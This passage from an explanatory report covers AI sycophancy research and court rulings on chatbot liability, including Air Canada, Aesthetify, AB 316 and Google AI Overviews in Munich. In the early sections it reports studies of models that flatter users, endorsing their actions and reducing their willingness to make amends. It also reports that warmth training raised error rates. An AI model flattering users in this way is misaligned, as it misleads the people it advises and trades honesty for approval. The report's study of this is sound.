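The model that OpenAI restored was probably sycophantic too, though less blatantly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies on requests for personal advice. Overall, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. According to the study's 2025 preprint, one of these models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the withdrawn update.

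One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had decided that the poster did. The models had to give a verdict without qualification, and they sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In the other parts, the researchers excluded replies that took no clear side, including most of those giving general advice. The figures therefore describe how models lean when they take a side, and a typical conversation may contain much more hedging.

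The researchers measured the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much the approving version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving one.

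| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproving ones.

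These effects are large, but they overstate the effect of flattery alone. There was no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so each figure combines the effect of an approving reply with that of a disapproving one. The researchers chose this design because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Compared with getting no advice, the effect of flattery might be much smaller. For the live chats, the researchers also chose conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

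The results on trust help to explain OpenAI's mistake. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to want to use the approving chatbot again. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. A company that judged its models by users' opinions would have kept the more flattering one.

### Warmth, memory and a human-like manner

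A friendly, human-like manner could add to a chatbot's influence by making people more willing to believe it or by changing what it tells them. The evidence for the second effect is stronger.

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, warm and informal replies affected people's judgement no more than neutral, machine-like ones. In the second, participants trusted the reply more if they thought a human had written it, but approval swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Labelling the adviser as an AI therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery.

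Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested human-like cues on 2,400 people in six countries. Some talked with a chatbot that had a robot icon and a factual tone. Others talked with one called Alex, or a local equivalent, which had a human icon, varied its response speed, used emojis, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants rated Alex about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale and wrote more to it. In a game with real incentives, they then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the two versions received practically the same amount.

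Participants did not rate the human-like version as more competent or intelligent, which may be why they trusted it no more. Results also differed by country. Human-like cues raised reported trust in Brazil, while one version lowered it in Japan, but these findings are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The conversations were short and covered everyday subjects such as food. Entrusting points to a chatbot is also quite different from believing what it says about a medical symptom or a lease. The four researchers did this work at Google Research, and Google sells chatbots, but their result fits what Cheng and colleagues found about style.

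First-person opinions may affect users differently. "I think you were right" reads like an outsider's verdict, although the model has only the user's side of the story. None of these experiments tested first-person wording separately, but Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, as one would expect of an outsider's verdict.

Memory can make an assistant more likely to agree with its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without information from those conversations. A short profile of the user increased agreement by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference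 in GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, so the effect does not look inevitable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with fictional users and found that a profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. Conversations with a different fictional person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Apparently any kind of personal conversation can increase inappropriate agreement, even if the model knows little about the current user. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

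*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that manner affects accuracy. The researchers took replies from real conversations, rewrote them in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

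The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user wrote that they were sad. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user was deferential towards the model. Training on the same conversations in a cold, direct style produced no such loss, so the training process itself probably did not cause it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict better. Many companies want this warmth, however. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users.

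The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. A developer that relied on such tests would have seen little wrong, as OpenAI did when it ran automated tests on the April update.

### OpenAI's own rules on manipulation

OpenAI's main public rules for its models are in the Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy before the April update. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), promises transparency about the important rules behind the models' behaviour and the reasons for them. It also says that personalisation should not override any rules above the lowest rank unless the law requires it. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow these principles but does not require them to, although its usage policies still apply.

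The April update exposed a weakness in this approach. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for whether the model followed it. OpenAI conceded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good.

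OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate set of rules for the gravest dangers, sets out when a model is too risky to release without safeguards. On 15 April 2025, nine days before the flattering update began to reach users, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covered. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

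The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI as saying it made the change because many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. Either way, persuasion no longer triggered the framework's formal review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that in this review an internal safety group advises the company's leadership, which can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

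OpenAI returned to the subject in 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but manipulation is the only one of the four without tiers describing increasingly dangerous abilities. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

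Neither framework fits the April update well. Both concentrate on severe harm, and the 2026 one gives the example of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. Its account of manipulation focuses on organised campaigns, such as interference in elections. Flattery does a little harm to each of a great many people, and it can be unintended. Monitoring caught the update only after it had reached users, although Cheng and colleagues could have measured the fault before release with a few thousand prompts.

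### Who could have made OpenAI answer

Kun requires information, discussion and sanction, and OpenAI supplied much of the information unprompted. It described how it trains and tests its models, admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts, withdrew the update and promised changes. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, had called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

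But Willison could not have compelled OpenAI to publish a second post, and no one could require it to say how many users had taken part in the A/B test or exactly what the testers had reported. It is hard to see who could have penalised the company if it had published nothing.

Kun says market pressure works on makers of Wi-Fi equipment, who submit to testing because customers will not buy a hotspot that fails to connect to their devices. Buyers notice that failure at once. People tend to rate flattery highly and come back for more, though, so customers may reward companies for it. Public complaints did help in April, and OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. But that flattery was crude enough to notice, and a milder version might have stayed in place.

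Regulators had few legal grounds for acting against the update. The CMA and similar bodies can act against firms that mislead consumers, but they would have had to treat flattery as a misleading practice. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm" and suggest that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before release.

A user who sued would also have struggled to prove that a statement like "You did the right thing" was false, which is harder than proving that a doctor's title was invented. The user would then have had to show that the statement changed what they did. Carelessness might have been easier to prove, because OpenAI had published the evidence: the risk was known, the company had no test for it, and some testers had doubts before launch. The usefulness of those details to a plaintiff also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer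 a less detailed post next time. The lawsuits over GPT-4o filed later in 2025 concern much graver harm than bad advice about a quarrel.

OpenAI restored the older model and promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality and notice of future updates. Neither of its posts offered anything to people who had acted on the flattering answers, such as a warning in the affected conversations. Someone who ended a friendship that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement would have had to read the news or OpenAI's blog to learn that the company had withdrawn the model.

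## Air Canada, Aesthetify and the chatbots on their websites

OpenAI offered nothing to people who had acted on ChatGPT's flattery, but Jake Moffatt got some of his money back from Air Canada. He had bought two flights after the chatbot on the airline's website gave him a wrong answer, and he took the airline to a tribunal. The tribunal's decision and the later judgment against Aesthetify are the best-known rulings on chatbots that businesses put on their own websites. Both companies argued that they were not responsible for the chatbot's answers, and both lost.

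### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the reply, in which the chatbot told passengers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" to claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

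The same day, an Air Canada employee told Moffatt by phone that each flight would cost about 380 Canadian dollars at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight back, then applied for a refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply in February 2023, Air Canada admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. It still refused the refund.

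The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. It decided the case in February 2024 from the documents, without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The tribunal treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. In Canadian law, claimants must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, that it did so negligently, that they reasonably relied on the statement, and that their reliance caused a loss.

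The duty of care followed from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer, and the reply was plainly wrong. The test also applies only if the statement was the defendant's, which Air Canada disputed. It argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

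The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of Air Canada's position, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument is even harder to defend because, taken literally, it would also have excused the airline for mistakes by its human staff.

On negligence, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline's main defence was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following a link in the chatbot's reply. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He therefore found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the reply. A customer who has just read a clear answer has little reason to look for a different one, especially from the same company.

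Moffatt said they would not have flown at such short notice if they had known they would have to pay full fare. The tribunal believed this partly because Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and then pursued the refund in line with the chatbot's instructions. Average effects from experiments cannot provide this sort of evidence about an individual.

Damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced rate, including taxes and charges. Air Canada gave no evidence of its actual bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted the $380 Moffatt had heard on the telephone. It awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in all. Two errors of $10 each seem to have lowered the damages. The tickets add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, and the flight out at the reduced rate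 comes to $464.23, not $474.23. By the tribunal's method, the damages should have been $670.88.

### How far the Air Canada decision reaches

McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* that the tribunal can hear claims of up to $5,000. Its decisions do not bind other courts. Hedley (2024) alerted fellow scholars of private law to the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, five days after the decision came out. He called it a "low-level decision" and thought its analysis of the problem rather superficial, but he expected many similar cases to follow.

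The thin evidence also limits what the decision can show. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of system its chatbot was. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer who wrote a book on computer law that courts have cited, points out that the airline could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. The airline also does not seem to have relied on any website terms that disclaimed liability. It referred to the contract terms in its tariff but never supplied them, and the tribunal would not accept its description of them without the text. The case therefore gives little idea of how a deployer with good records and a good lawyer would do.

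The Air Canada case may not have involved AI. In an update to his commentary, Sookman cites an article published by the Canadian Bar Association reporting that the airline's chatbot was not developed using AI. If so, a person probably wrote the misleading reply. Yet the decision has become a standard citation on AI errors. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, introduces it under a heading about hallucinations.

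The result was unsurprising for a conventional program. Sookman cites a 1972 US appeals court decision that held an insurance company to a policy renewal its computer had made, and a Canadian judge who wrote, "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." The older cases rest partly on the idea that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to. That is much less true of a language model, which can produce a sentence that nobody wrote or expected. Aesthetify based its defence on this difference.

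### Why the German court called the answers Aesthetify's own

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided the case on 12 May 2026 (file number 4 UKl 3/25). Higher regional courts mostly hear appeals, but the German law firm Härting explains that cases brought under the law the consumer association used start there.

German unfair-competition law prohibits misleading "commercial acts", which are acts by a person that benefit a business and are directly connected with selling its goods or services. Aesthetify accepted that its chatbot had given three false answers about its doctors' titles, but argued that these answers were not the company's acts. It said the chatbot calculated probabilities and worked autonomously within set limits, so no human had decided what any particular answer would be. It also argued that nobody could tell what had caused the false answers, and that its contractor, Curia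 Consulting, had set up the chatbot.

The court rejected all of this. It held that a person's conduct includes what they do through technical means. It relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts from customers' entries. That ruling treated generating a contract as an act of the company behind the software, although no person was involved in any individual document. The Hamm judges saw no important legal difference between that software and the chatbot. Aesthetify and its contractor had decided to put the chatbot on the website with that setup, even though no one at the company had decided on the three answers.

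The court acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. The contract software combined passages written by people, and a lawyer could have read them all before launch, whereas nobody can read everything a language model might say. The court thought this made no difference, because both systems handled each request without human involvement and the chatbot drew mainly on material it had been given. The second reason does not fit the facts very well, since that material contained no false statement about the two doctors.

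The court's argument from control is stronger. After the complaint, Aesthetify easily fixed the chatbot with a new instruction and a word filter. The court took this to show that the company could set the chatbot's limits. It therefore considered the chatbot a tool for communicating with potential patients, which the company controlled enough for the answers to count as the company's own conduct.

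At this point the court was only deciding whose conduct the answers were. It did not need to find that Aesthetify had been careless, or that blocking a word after a complaint amounted to controlling everything the chatbot said. A deployer that cannot reconfigure its chatbot can usually still switch it off, as Aesthetify did when the association's letter arrived. Almost any business would probably pass this test for a chatbot on its own website.

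Under this reasoning, a company that quickly repairs its chatbot also supplies evidence that it controlled the chatbot. This probably won't discourage many repairs, because leaving the fault in place would risk more false answers and more claims against the company.

Hiring Curia did not help Aesthetify either, because the same law makes a business answer for its contractors. The company also relied on a rule that makes businesses such as online marketplaces liable for other people's violations only if they have failed in a duty to check or intervene. The court replied that the violation was Aesthetify's own and that the chatbot was not another person. It also found that a 2013 Federal Court ruling on a search engine's autocomplete suggestions did not help Aesthetify, because the type of liability in that ruling no longer applies to unfair competition. Sixteen days later, a regional court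 in Munich similarly treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026).

The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if its only duty had been to take reasonable precautions. People considering a cosmetic procedure care whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported on botched procedures for years. The company knew this, since its website had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked there. (In July 2025 it denied having done so, but it admitted it eight days before the hearing.) A careful business would therefore have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The fix was easy, so the company could have made it before launch.

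The court's reasoning relies partly on hindsight, since fixing one known error is easy, but a deployer preparing a launch has to guess which of many possible errors to prevent. It still seems fair here, because the question was so predictable and the court expects particular care in health matters. This part of the judgment may be the most useful to other deployers, since it implies that they should start with the questions customers are most likely to ask and the answers that would do the most damage if wrong. The court's approach also resembles the search for careless human decisions that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects of English courts.

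### What customers know about chatbots

Aesthetify finally argued that the false answers could not have affected anyone's decision. It said people know that AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The court replied that general experience did not show this. It said many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen to communicate with customers through a chatbot if customers distrusted it.

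The judges cited no research on how much people trust machines, and the experiments only partly support them. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. This undermines Aesthetify's defence but doesn't support the claim that people trust machines more. The remark about the company's choice is less convincing, because businesses also install chatbots to save money. Still, a company will struggle to argue that customers should not have believed its chatbot when the chatbot answers a question about qualifications and immediately offers an appointment.

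Aesthetify relied on what the public generally knows about AI. A clear warning next to each answer might have given it a better argument, and disclaimers helped OpenAI win a defamation case in the United States in 2025. But a warning to check everything would seem inconsistent with an offer to book an appointment immediately.

The court left open whether a deployer must also answer for a false statement that a user provokes with a slanted question. It described the questions in this case as neither slanted nor suggestive. The second question, which asked what specialist title the doctors had, assumed they had one, but the chatbot had already said so. This gap could matter a great deal, because chatbots became much less accurate when Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions. If deployers were excused whenever a question contained a mistake, customers who were honestly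 confused would lose protection when they most needed a correction. An exception only for people who try to trick a chatbot would do much less harm.

Repairing the chatbot did not end the case. German law presumes that someone who has broken this rule will break it again, and normally only a binding promise to pay a penalty for any repetition removes that presumption. Aesthetify never made that promise. It now has to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. It could apparently have settled the matter in April 2025 by signing the promise and paying the same €260. If it breaks the order, a court can impose detention as an alternative to the fine, and the two doctors, as managing directors, would serve it.

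The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions about attribution were new. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June 2026, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) described the case that month as still on appeal. The Federal Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. It could uphold the result on narrower grounds, such as how predictable the question was.

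### With and without a victim

Moffatt had to prove that they relied on the chatbot and lost money. The German association, which was asking for an order about future conduct, did not have to prove reliance, financial loss or fault on Aesthetify's part.

Suppose a patient had booked an injection because of the chatbot's answer and then sued Aesthetify under the Canadian test. The patient would have had to show that they would not otherwise have booked, and to put a value on the difference between an injection from a specialist and one from a doctor without the title. If the injection went well, that difference might be small. Under the German rule, an association could have acted against a chatbot statement like Air Canada's before any passenger had bought a ticket, but the order would not have refunded Moffatt's fare.

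Lawsuits by associations are therefore a good fit for cases where a chatbot misleads many people slightly and few could prove that its answer changed their decision. Individual claims work best when the facts are as clear as Moffatt's, with a screenshot, a same-day booking and a definite overpayment. Even then, the refund took fifteen months, and $812 is little deterrent to an airline.

DLA Piper suggests that the two rulings may point to a trend of courts effectively holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for chatbots on their own websites. That fairly describes the main reasoning in the German case. The Canadian tribunal formally required negligence, but it had so little evidence that it inferred carelessness mainly from the false answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A better-prepared defendant could still test whether the negligence requirement makes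 a practical difference.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

A California law, AB 316, deals with part of Aesthetify's argument. In force since 1 January 2026, it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law would cover the developer of a model, the contractor who adapts it and the business that puts it on a website. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

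Legislators wanted to rule out this argument before any defendant succeeded with it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found none who had and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. The analysis quotes a BBC article that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) cited Rivers's remark that the airline's responsibility should have been obvious, and described the bill as an attempt to codify the "obvious". One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, wanted to settle the point immediately rather than wait decades for lawsuits to do so.

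TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, warned that the ban could lead to strict liability for any harm associated with AI. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, another opponent, also feared that courts would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to other issues. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final law still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, the three issues the opponents had named.

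Causation is about whether the AI's answer led to the harm, and foreseeability is about whether a careful defendant could have expected the harm. Comparative fault divides the blame among everyone involved, possibly including the person suing. In a California court, Aesthetify could not have defended itself by saying that its chatbot acted on its own. It could still have argued that no careful business would have expected the false answers, or that Curia was to blame.

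Allowing arguments about foreseeability may weaken the law. The Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis predicting that defendants would argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably. According to that analysis, the bill sought "to foreclose" that argument, but the final text expressly permits evidence about foreseeability. A company can no longer argue that the AI acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody could have known what the AI would do. The second argument is at least easier to examine, because it raises questions about what the company tested and what earlier complaints it had received.

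The law doesn't make any other part of a claim easier to prove, as one of the bill's supporters acknowledged. Moffatt would still have had to show negligence, reliance and loss. DLA Piper knew of no American court that had decided a similar case by June 2026, so the law's effect on ordinary website chatbots is still uncertain.

### What deployers and insurers are doing

Much of the public response to these rulings has come from lawyers and trade publications, so advice to businesses is easier to find than evidence of what they have done. ZWP online, a German dental publication, told practices that a chatbot's statements count as their own. In November 2026, *KI-Chatbots* (2026) gave a similar warning to insurance brokers and sales organisations.

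Marian Klingebiel of the law firm Unverzagt, who wrote the part on the German ruling in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), recommends combining measures such as filters that block certain topics, handing difficult questions to a person, continuous monitoring and spot checks. DLA Piper stresses testing and auditing, especially in regulated fields such as health and finance. On the Hamm court's main reasoning, a deployer that took all these measures could still be ordered to stop if its chatbot said something misleading. But the measures should make false answers rarer, and they could provide a defence where the claimant has to prove negligence.

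Aesthetify's filter removes the word *Facharzt* from its chatbot's answers, which presumably also stops the chatbot from correctly describing a doctor who does have a specialist title. A filter for one word could also miss a claim made in other words, such as "leading expert in cosmetic surgery". For important facts like qualifications, prices and refund rules, it may be safer for a person to write the answer and the chatbot to repeat it unchanged. Somebody then has to keep that answer up to date, and it can still be wrong, as happened at Air Canada if its chatbot really was a conventional program.

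Records are just as important. The key evidence in Moffatt's case was the customer's screenshot, and Aesthetify could not explain its chatbot's answers. A useful log would contain the question and answer, the model version, the instructions in force and any text the system had looked up. Together with pre-launch test results, such a log could help a deployer show that it had been careful or establish whether its contractor was at fault. It could also show a claimant that the company had seen the same error before and had not fixed it.

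Härting concludes from the Hamm judgment that companies must act quickly when they learn of a violation, which will often be only after the chatbot has given a false answer, because nobody can foresee every answer. Aesthetify acted quickly on the technical side, but ended up in court because it refused to sign the promise.

Insurance is harder to assess. PYMNTS wrote in July 2026 that insurers, courts and regulators were making businesses pay for answers that chatbots invent. The two cases suggest why insurers might be cautious. Aesthetify had to pay the costs of a lawsuit and rework its chatbot but owed no customer compensation, so a policy that covered only compensation would have done little for it. Air Canada owed very little, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while an employee who misremembers a refund rule misleads only the customers that employee serves.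 If 10,000 passengers had relied on the reply that Moffatt received and each had lost as much, the damages would have come to about $6.5 million.

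## Google's AI Overviews before a Munich court

Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots gave wrong answers about their own companies, but Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, can be wrong about anyone, including businesses that have never dealt with Google. In January 2026, the summaries were wrong about two German publishers. Google developed the system and offers it to the public, so it could not blame a contractor. It argued instead that it ran a search engine, which only showed what other people had written.

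The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) rejected that argument on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26.

### How the overviews mixed up separate businesses

One claimant is a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history as GeraMond. On 20 January, a search for "Verlagshaus24" and *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam, produced an overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete suggested the word to people who typed the company's name, so someone could make this search without already suspecting a scam.

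The overview described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to subscription traps, in which customers unknowingly take out paid subscriptions, and named two other firms in brackets, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. According to the overview, the company also changed its name often, ignored letters and demanded more money from customers who had already paid. Its advice to readers included refusing unjustified demands and finding a lawyer. A search six days later produced a different text, which also began with "Yes". It gave Medienverlag24 as another name for Verlagshaus24 and described bills for "Premium Gold" packages that followed telephone calls many people could not remember.

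The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms, and Google did not substantively rebut it. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. Nobody established why the system treated the businesses as one, but their similar names are an obvious possible cause. The accusation in the search terms may also have contributed, as false details did in Suzgun and colleagues' tests.

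Google also submitted customer reviews and forum posts criticising the publishers, for example over subscriptions people had paid for but not received. The overviews therefore seem to have combined ordinary complaints about the publishers with somebody else's alleged scam.

### The complaint to Google

On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google demanding a binding promise to stop, and sent a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

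The overviews changed at some point before the judgment. They now included a warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that it had met its obligations. The new text shows that the system could produce a better answer, but not that anyone at Google had acted on the complaint.

### Why the court treated the overviews as Google's statements

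German law lets people demand that someone stop violating their rights, even if the violator was not at fault. It distinguishes those who cause the violation directly from those who only contribute to it. Courts usually put search engine operators in the second group, so an operator whose results link to a defamatory page has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. Google argued that its AI Overviews should be treated the same way, so the case depended on whether the overviews were Google's own statements.

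The court first noted that the overviews answered the query with "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings that none of the linked pages used, and finished with recommendations. It gave more weight to the fact that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequently changing names. Those claims first appeared in the overviews, so Google could not have been passing on someone else's statement. The court attributed the claims to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone could influence the algorithms.

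The argument from content is more convincing than the one from presentation, which would make Google the author of even a perfectly faithful overview, since every summary rephrases its sources. The court seems willing to accept that result. Some of the accusations, such as the ignored letters, may have come from customer reviews, but the court held Google responsible for those too, because the reviews did not contain them in that wording.

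### Protection for hosts and search engines

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users is not liable for illegal content until it knows about it, provided that it then acts quickly. (The comparable American rule is Section 230.) In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators, Oster and Busch (2026) argue that this protection does not apply to AI answers, because it covers only information that a user has provided. In their view, even a bullet-point summary of a Wikipedia article is the operator's own content, although a clearly marked quotation would not be. The EU adopted the act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters did not have AI search engines in mind.

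The Munich court agreed that Google was not merely a host here. It also noted that the act does not prevent national courts from ordering a company to end a violation, which was all the publishers wanted. The act's protection would matter more in a claim for damages.

Google had a better chance with the special treatment that German case law gives search engines. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice refused to require search engines to check pages before linking to them. It reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and cannot investigate what they wrote.

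The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to overviews. Google can check an overview against its source pages without contacting their authors. Search also works without overviews, because a list of links already makes the mass of information manageable. Many people may find overviews convenient, but the court did not consider that grounds for special protection. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

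Comparing the overview with its sources would have revealed the worst error in this case, because the law firm's warning did not mention the publishers. It would not reveal a falsehood that an overview copies accurately from a web page. The court's reasoning is therefore stronger for invented connections than for accusations somebody else had already published.

### Victims with nobody to sue

As a fallback, Google argued that it should have to act only on obvious violations, as it does with ordinary search results. It said the publishers' complaint had not revealed one, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected to the other firms.

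The court saw that this would leave many victims without a remedy. A business that finds a false accusation on an ordinary web page can sue whoever wrote it, even if the search engine need not remove the link. The publishers had no such author to sue, because the law firm had written about someone else and none of the other linked pages made the connection. If Google could also refuse to act because the falsehood was not obvious, nobody would have to correct it. The same would be true of most false claims about business relationships, because an outsider can rarely tell at a glance who works with whom.

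The judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains. They did not need to, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google still had not compared the overviews with their sources.

### Can readers be expected to check the links?

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check an overview by following its links. The court accepted that this might be true, but said that people are generally liable for a statement even if others could disprove it by further research.

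The court compared users of overviews with what German press law calls "front-page readers", who see a newspaper's headlines but never open it. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it. An overview is also complete, so the court thought users would usually see no reason to look further. It added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

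The comparison is good, and if anything it favours Google, because headlines at least encourage people to read the article. Checking the source might not have helped much in this case. Somebody who opened the law firm's warning would have found an article about a different business, but because they had just read that the two were connected, they could easily have taken the article as confirmation.

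The judges also relied on the fact that nothing in the overviews indicated they might be unreliable. Press accounts that mention a disclaimer are hard to reconcile with the judgment, which reproduces both overviews with the label "Overview with AI" and link symbols but no warning. A three-dot symbol next to each overview opened a box headed "Information on the source". The judgment does not quote the explanations in the box, which may have included a warning, but users would have had to open the box to see it. The first overview advised people to read customer reviews on other sites, but this advice was about judging the publisher and did not suggest that the overview itself could be wrong.

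The court did not say whether a prominent warning would have changed the result. A warning would have weakened the finding that readers had no reason to check, but the general rule about statements that others could disprove would still have applied. Even then, the publishers, like the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, would have depended on other people to check.

### An opinion that nobody held

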